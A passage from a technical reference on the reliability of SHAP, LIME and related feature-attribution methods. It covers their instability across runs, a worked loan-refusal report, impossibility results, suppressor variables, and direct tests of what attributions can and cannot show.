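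Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula for the distance baseline gives about 0.125, more than ten times the average distances given earlier between explanations from random rows and the full-data reference. The baseline uses a total credit of 0.4 for every prediction, even if the actual attributions are much smaller. The top-three baseline, however, is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. Hwang and colleagues warn that the baselines are not significance tests, and that the ten pairs are not independent because they share five runs.

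Their figures for the leading feature need no baseline. The table covers one neural network, FT-Transformer, with random and with thinned background rows.

| Data set | Two runs have different leading features (random / thinned rows) | Five runs do not all agree on the leading feature (random / thinned rows) |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% / 4.9% | 8.1% / 10.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% / 7.3% | 11.4% / 15.2% |
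| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% / 32.0% | 67.7% / 62.0% |

For about two-thirds of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the "most important" feature depended on the run. The other two data sets were far more stable, and thinning gave no improvement there. For several models on Give Me Some Credit, feature rankings could change more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, possibly because the attributions were small and close together.

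Using more background rows reduced disagreement. For the same network on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 random rows and 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, disagreement rounded to zero when every run used all 313 training rows, as it should when the program also covers every coalition. On German Credit, the top three for the neural networks still differed in 9% to 13% of comparisons with all 790 training rows, probably because the program sampled 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions.

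KernelSHAP covered every coalition on three of the four data sets, so the seed problem affects it only on German Credit, where the main results mix coalition noise with background noise. Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with the explainer setting fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two small data sets, and less on the two large ones.

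They recommend reporting several runs together. For the refused applicant from the start of this reference, the model predicted bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. Across five runs, savings status had a median attribution of 0.055, ranked between first and fourth, and reached the top three in three runs. Existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. No feature reached the top three in four or more runs. This applicant is an extreme case, since three features met that standard for the median applicant in German Credit.

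### Narrow intervals around the wrong target

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They treat each coefficient as uncertain and report a credible interval, a range that should contain it with a stated probability. They also estimate how many more samples a user needs:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S$$

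S is the number of samples so far, s² is the weighted squared error of the fit per sample, π̄ is the average sample weight, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in this formula it is half the width. With s² = 0.04, π̄ = 0.5, W = 0.02 and S = 200, the formula gives about 2,900 more samples. For images of handwritten digits, the estimated number of samples ranged from 200 to 20,000 depending on the image and the required precision, so a single fixed number would have suited few of them.

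"Reliable Post hoc Explanations: Modeling Uncertainty in Explainability" computed 95% intervals from 100 samples and checked how often they contained the result from 10,000 samples. They did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP, depending on the data. The intervals therefore predict fairly well what the same method would return with more samples. Because the 10,000-sample result came from the same method, the test could not detect whether that method estimates a different quantity from the one the user wants.

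Such an interval can be narrow even when the estimate is far from the attribution someone wanted. For the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, BayesSHAP on marginal values would, with enough samples, give very narrow intervals around 0.5 and 0, but someone who wanted the conditional attribution of x₂ would still be off by 0.2. Slack and colleagues also report a second kind of uncertainty, which measures how badly the linear fit matches the model. It can warn of a poor approximation, but here it would be close to zero because the marginal value function is exactly additive.

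Agreement between runs can even come from information that has nothing to do with the samples. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, combine LIME's estimate with a prior guess, which might come from another explanation method. In a simplified case with one feature, the result is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\beta$$

where μ₀ is the prior guess, β̂ the estimate from n samples, λ the confidence in the prior, α the precision of the observations and w the sample weight. Suppose the prior guess is 0.10 and gets three-quarters of the weight, while the samples average 0.30. The result averages 0.15, and its scatter between runs is a quarter of what the samples alone would give. If the prior guess is good, the result is more accurate as well as more stable. If the correct coefficient is 0.30, the runs agree closely on a number that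 is half as large as it should be.

### Changing the target on purpose

The last step is to repeat the calculation with another reasonable value function or comparison group. This works best when the user first writes down the conclusion to be tested, for example "income lowered the score more than any other feature". The report can then say whether the conclusion holds under both choices and, if it doesn't, has to state which target it applies to. Averaging the two sets of attributions would estimate neither target.

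Sarpong and Commey propose a similar order for investigating disagreement between methods. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures each method's error against a run with a larger budget. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as substantive disagreement.

A conclusion that holds under every change may still be wrong for the user's purpose. For example, a feature can have a large attribution in both the marginal and conditional versions even though changing it in the world would not affect the outcome.

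### A report for one loan decision

The report below is for an invented applicant whom a lender refused. The model uses 20 features and predicted a 31% probability of default, above the lender's limit of 20%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which entries on this application raise the model's prediction above its average for approved applicants? |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Comparison group | The 40,000 applicants approved last year, with an average prediction of 0.08 |
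| Output scale | Probability of default |
| Estimator | KernelSHAP with paired sampling and no ℓ1 penalty, averaged over ten runs |
| Budget | 1,000 pairs of coalitions and 1,000 new background rows per run, or about 20 million model evaluations in total |
| Result | Debt-to-income ratio +0.11, missed payments +0.07, time in current job +0.03, the other 17 features +0.02 together |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals no wider than ±0.005 for the three named features, covering both coalition and background sampling |
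| Check against exact values | Average error below 0.0005 with ten features held fixed and the other ten enumerated |
| Other targets | Same order compared with all applicants; the conditional version puts missed payments first |
| Permitted conclusion | Compared with approved applicants, the debt-to-income ratio on this application raised the model's prediction most, followed by missed payments |

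The intervals come from the scatter between runs. The largest standard deviation was 0.006, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.0019, and multiplying by 2.26 (the 95% value for ten runs) gives a margin of 0.0043. The three named features differ from one another by at least 0.04, so their order is secure.

Compared with all applicants, whose average prediction is 0.12, the marginal attributions are 0.09 for the debt ratio and 0.05 for missed payments. The conditional attributions for the same group are 0.06 and 0.08. The lender can therefore say that the formula's output depended most on the debt ratio, but not that the debt ratio was the most informative fact about the applicant. It also can't use the report to promise that paying off debt would lead to approval. The lender did not vary the training seed, because the question is about the model that made the decision.

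Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The loan report covers about half of the items.

| Checklist item | In the loan report? |
|---|---|
| Model, training context and output | Partly; it needs the model type, version and training data |
| Feature definitions and display | Partly; it needs to say how it treats categories and rounding |
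| Baseline or reference distribution | Yes |
| Value function | Yes |
| Path or coalition sampling | Yes |
| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | No |
| Budget, seeds and uncertainty | Yes, apart from the seeds |
| Sanity check with a randomised model or randomised data | No |
| Faithfulness and stability measures | No |
| Known failure modes | Partly, through the comparison with other targets |

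Of the missing items, a list of the axioms would add little, since every exact Shapley value satisfies them for its own value function. Randomising the model's weights and checking that the attributions change is worthwhile, because it can reveal that a program is explaining the wrong model. The checklist, in turn, has no separate entry for the user's question in plain words or for the permitted conclusion, and an applicant would need both.

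A report can easily leave out an error. Sarpong and Commey's own example describes a credit-risk explanation from TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows and states that there is "no sampling error". TreeSHAP samples no coalitions, but if the rows are a random sample of the training data, the report should still give the standard error from choosing them.

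## What an accurate attribution does not tell you

If a program has evaluated every coalition, the background rows suit the question, and the user chose the value function deliberately, the attributions contain no error. Some common conclusions still don't follow from them, as two small games show.

| Game | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
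| Cancelling | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the OR game, a lender's model outputs 1 (refuse) for anyone with high debt or a missed payment. The applicant has both and is compared with someone who has neither. In the cancelling game, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 2x₂), the row is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Adding feature 1 raises the output by 1 if feature 2 is absent and lowers it by 1 if feature 2 is present, so its average contribution is zero.

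### Large shares and changed decisions

The applicant in the OR game learns that the debt and the missed payment each account for half of the refusal. The applicant might then pay off the debt, but the model would still refuse, because the missed payment is enough by itself. Changing a feature with a small share can also change the decision. In the earlier hiring example, being male received only 0.05, yet the model would have rejected the same applicant if the form had said "female".

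The subset formula explains both cases. Resetting feature i alone changes the output by v(D) − v(D∖{i}). The Shapley value averages this contribution with others and gives it a weight of 1/d. With 20 features, 95% of the weight goes to contributions in which at least one other feature is also absent. In the loan report in the previous section, the debt ratio contributed 0.11 of the predicted risk of 0.31, and the lender's limit was 0.20. Replacing the applicant's debt ratio with a typical one is guaranteed to lower the risk by 0.11, exactly to the limit, only if the model is additive.

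*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives a case where the shares carry almost no information about how changing a feature would affect the output. If a model multiplies independent features that all have mean zero, the expected output stays at zero until every feature is known, so all the features get equal shares. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and x = (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. But raising x₁ by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 adds 10.

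Shares can also depend on how many columns carry the same information. If we add an exact copy of feature 2 to this example and use the conditional value function, feature 1 gets 2/3, and feature 2 and its copy get 1/6 each. Together they get 1/3, down from the 1/2 that feature 2 had alone, although every prediction on real rows is the same. Two fairness audits could therefore report different shares for a sensitive attribute if only one of them included a perfect proxy as a feature.

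### Zero credit for features that matter, and credit for features that don't

In the cancelling game, feature 1 has an attribution of zero, but resetting the feature would raise the output from −1 to 0. Yet people treat zeros as proof of no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival. That may have been true, but the Shapley values could not establish it. Dropping the criterion and recomputing the hazard ratio would test this directly.

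Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model in which the only feature that matters to a prediction gets an attribution of zero. The model has two binary inputs, and all four combinations are equally likely. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. For the row (1, 1), feature 1 contributes +1/4 if it is added first and −1/4 if it is added second, which averages to 0. Feature 2 gets 1/4, even though changing x₂ alone would not change the prediction.

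Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a definition of relevance from logic. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. One of their examples is the rule "if x₁ = 1, output x₂; otherwise output x₃". Imagine a bank that judges existing customers (x₁ = 1) by their payment record x₂ and new customers by a reference x₃. An existing customer with a bad record and a good reference has the row (1, 0, 1), and the bank refuses. The only minimal set that guarantees the refusal consists of the first two features, so the reference is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8 when all inputs are equally likely.

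That 1/8 is a correct answer to another question. Someone who knew nothing about the applicant would put the chance of approval at 1/2 and raise it to 3/4 after hearing about the good reference. The Shapley value counts that increase even though the customer's status makes the reference irrelevant in this case. An applicant who wants to know what to improve can therefore ignore the reference, but it matters to an analyst who wants to know which fields the rule uses across all applicants.

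These cases can also occur in larger models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. After critics asked how general the problem was, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extended the examples to regression models whose output changes at a limited rate. These existence proofs do not establish how often the problem occurs in trained models, and the 2023 paper leaves the distribution of such functions to further research.

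Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, so they replace it and keep the Shapley formula. Their new function sets v(S) = 1 if the values in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the bank customer, this gives 1/2 to status, 1/2 to the payment record and 0 to the reference. In their two-feature model, feature 1 gets all the credit. But for the applicant in the OR game, either problem alone guarantees the refusal, so the new function reproduces that game and each problem again gets 1/2. The replacement corrects the credit given to irrelevant features, but the applicant still can't tell from the scores which single change would help.

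A guarantee must also hold for every possible combination of inputs, including unrealistic ones. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check only a sample of rows. If no other row in the sample has the applicant's exact income, income alone appears to guarantee the prediction. Exact matching had the same problem with conditional expectations.

One study compared feature rankings from SHAP with rankings from its own scores on 11 data sets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top of the list, ranged from 0 for images of digits to 0.84 for the iris flower data. The study calls for researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. That is reasonable for conclusions that treat a SHAP score of zero as proof that a feature has no influence, but too broad if it includes studies that measure only average contributions against a stated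 background.

### The sign is not the slope

A feature can have a positive attribution even when raising it would lower the output, contrary to what many users assume. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives an example with one feature. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and the background distribution is standard normal, so the average output is 0. At x = 1 the attribution is +2, but the output is already at its maximum. At x = 1.5 the attribution is +1.75 and the slope is −1, so raising x lowers the output.

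The attribution compares x with typical values, while the slope gives the effect of a small step from x. In a linear model where the feature has a positive coefficient, both are positive if the feature's value is above average. If the value is below average, the attribution is negative, even though raising the feature would still raise the output.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this kind of example into a theorem about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients both do. *The Attribution Impossibility* wrongly summarises it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

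The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that the method would give its own function alone. The conditional Shapley value fails this second requirement when features are correlated. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, it gave 0.2 to feature 2, whose own function is zero. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients either.

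The result assumes that the features are continuous near x and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this last condition when the behaviour of interest is piecewise linear, but linear models do not.

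*Which test.* The user wants to know how the output changes as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. There are two candidate descriptions, such as "rises" and "falls", and the user must choose between them from the attributions alone. The *specificity* of a decision rule is its lowest probability of accepting the first description over all models for which it is true. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of choosing the second description over all models for which that is true. For every decision rule,

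$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1.

Two models with one feature show how the proof works. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives both an attribution of 1, even though the first model is rising at the input and the second is falling. The attribution can also change while the local behaviour stays the same. If the first model is unchanged near x = 1 but its output at 0 is lowered to −5, the attribution becomes 6.

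"No better than guessing" therefore describes the worst case. It does not mean that half of all SHAP values have the wrong sign, and a user who knows that the model is nearly linear can do much better. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over simple models. For example, suppose f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the background has mean 0 and mean square 0.75. At x = 1, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for 31% of the models.

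The experiments on trained networks used five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks per data set and 20 rows per network. In one test, attributions were used to judge whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range gave a higher average output than lowering it. In the other, they were used to judge whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

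The tests concern small changes to x, so they favour methods that use only the model's behaviour near x. SHAP compares x with rows from the whole training set, which makes its poor results less surprising, but they still matter for anyone who uses it to recommend small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient perfectly distinguishes features that matter from those that do not.

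### Suppressor variables

The remaining inference is from the model to the world. A *suppressor*, such as breakfast in the earlier glucose example, is not associated with the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high.

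Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the idea to two equations. The outcome z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, η is independent noise, and the features are

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, although x₂ alone cannot predict z better than chance. Suppose z = 1 and η = −2, so the row is (−1, −2) and the output is 1. The marginal attributions are −1 for feature 1 and +2 for feature 2. If η is standard normal, the conditional attributions are 0.12 and 0.88. On its own, x₁ = −1 suggests that z is negative, and x₂ corrects that mistake. Even the causal value function attributes the entire output to feature 2 here.

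Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for a more general version of the two-equation example, with correlated noise. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients give the suppressor nonzero attribution, and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to x that alters the prediction, change it too. The suppressor's weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The methods that give it exactly zero attribution use statistics from the data. The simplest takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the two-equation example.

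Haufe and colleagues conclude that a high attribution for a protected attribute does not necessarily mean that the model "uses" it, since the model may only be removing noise. The disagreement is partly about what "uses" means. Changing the age field alone changes the output, so the model does use age in the sense that the marginal value function measures. But this does not show that age has anything to do with the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model from importance as a relation to the target.

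Intervening in the world can also have a different effect from editing the model's input. If η rises by 1 in the world, x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1, and neither the prediction nor the outcome changes. But raising only the x₂ field by 1 lowers the prediction by 1.

Haufe and colleagues want any feature with a non-zero attribution to have a statistical association with the outcome. This is sensible when searching for individual predictors, but too strict as a general definition of importance. Suppose the outcome is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative, leave interactions to future work, and acknowledge that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the outcome.

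### Do SHAP and LIME recover relationships in data?

Researchers often interpret attributions as findings about the outcome itself. Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data, for instance by claiming that a feature with positive SHAP values promotes the outcome. The rate was 16.1% in leading journals.

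To test the practice, they simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 rows each, varying the number of features, the correlations, the curvature and the interactions. For each data set they trained many kinds of model and explained the best one. *Direction alignment* is the share of cases in which moving one feature shifts the explanation and the true outcome in the same direction. *Strength alignment* is the rank correlation between feature importance in the trained model and in the true formula.

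Strength alignment and direction alignment were both high on average, and SHAP generally did better than LIME. But in the worst data sets, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, as did LIME's direction alignment, which is close to chance. Correlation between features was the main property of the data that reduced alignment.

More accurate models had better explanations, but accuracy did not guarantee good ones. Wang and colleagues trained ten models per data set with accuracies within three percentage points of each other. In one data set, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Across data sets, agreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with strength alignment but only 0.33 with direction alignment. Agreement between models is therefore a much weaker check on claims that a feature raises or lowers the outcome than on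 claims about its strength.

The simulation favours SHAP in two ways, so SHAP could do worse on real data. First, the true ranking for SHAP comes from applying SHAP to the true formula, which assumes SHAP's definition of importance. Second, the simulated outcome is always a function of the features, whereas in the suppressor example the outcome helps to produce a feature.

### Direct tests and their cost

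Each of these questions has a more direct test than reading an attribution.

| Conclusion | Direct test | Result in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changing this feature would change the decision | Run the model on x with the proposed change | OR game: no single change works, but changing both does |
| The model does not use this feature | Vary it on many rows with the other entries fixed | Cancelling game: the output rises on some rows and falls on others |
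| Raising this feature slightly would raise the output | Compute the gradient, or take a small step each way | 2 − (x − 1)² at x = 1.5: the slope is −1 |
| This feature is associated with the outcome | Compare real outcomes at different values of the feature | Suppressor: no association |
| Changing this feature in the world would change the outcome | A randomised experiment, or a causal analysis with stated assumptions | Suppressor: no effect |

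Whether a direct test takes more computation than an attribution, as defenders of attributions often argue, depends on whether the user already has a change in mind. One model call is enough to check whether paying off a particular debt would reverse a refusal, while the loan report needed about 20 million evaluations to estimate its Shapley values. Searching for a change takes more calls, because with 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to try, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

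Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the cost of detecting sensitivity when the model's output can change only at a limited rate L. For one feature, n random evaluations within a distance δ detect a change of size ε with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a 92% detection rate. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 or so evaluations.

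Testing one change at a time can also miss what an attribution shows. In the OR game, this would give both features zero credit, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out. The Shapley values of 1/2 are a reasonable way to divide the credit for the refusal, and they can suggest which combinations to test first.

Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to discoveries it has contributed to in leading journals. They reject this defence because popularity cannot establish rigour. If other methods confirmed those discoveries, though, the discoveries do support using SHAP to find hypotheses, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to pick out potentially important features, then estimated their effects with causal forests, which are designed for that purpose.
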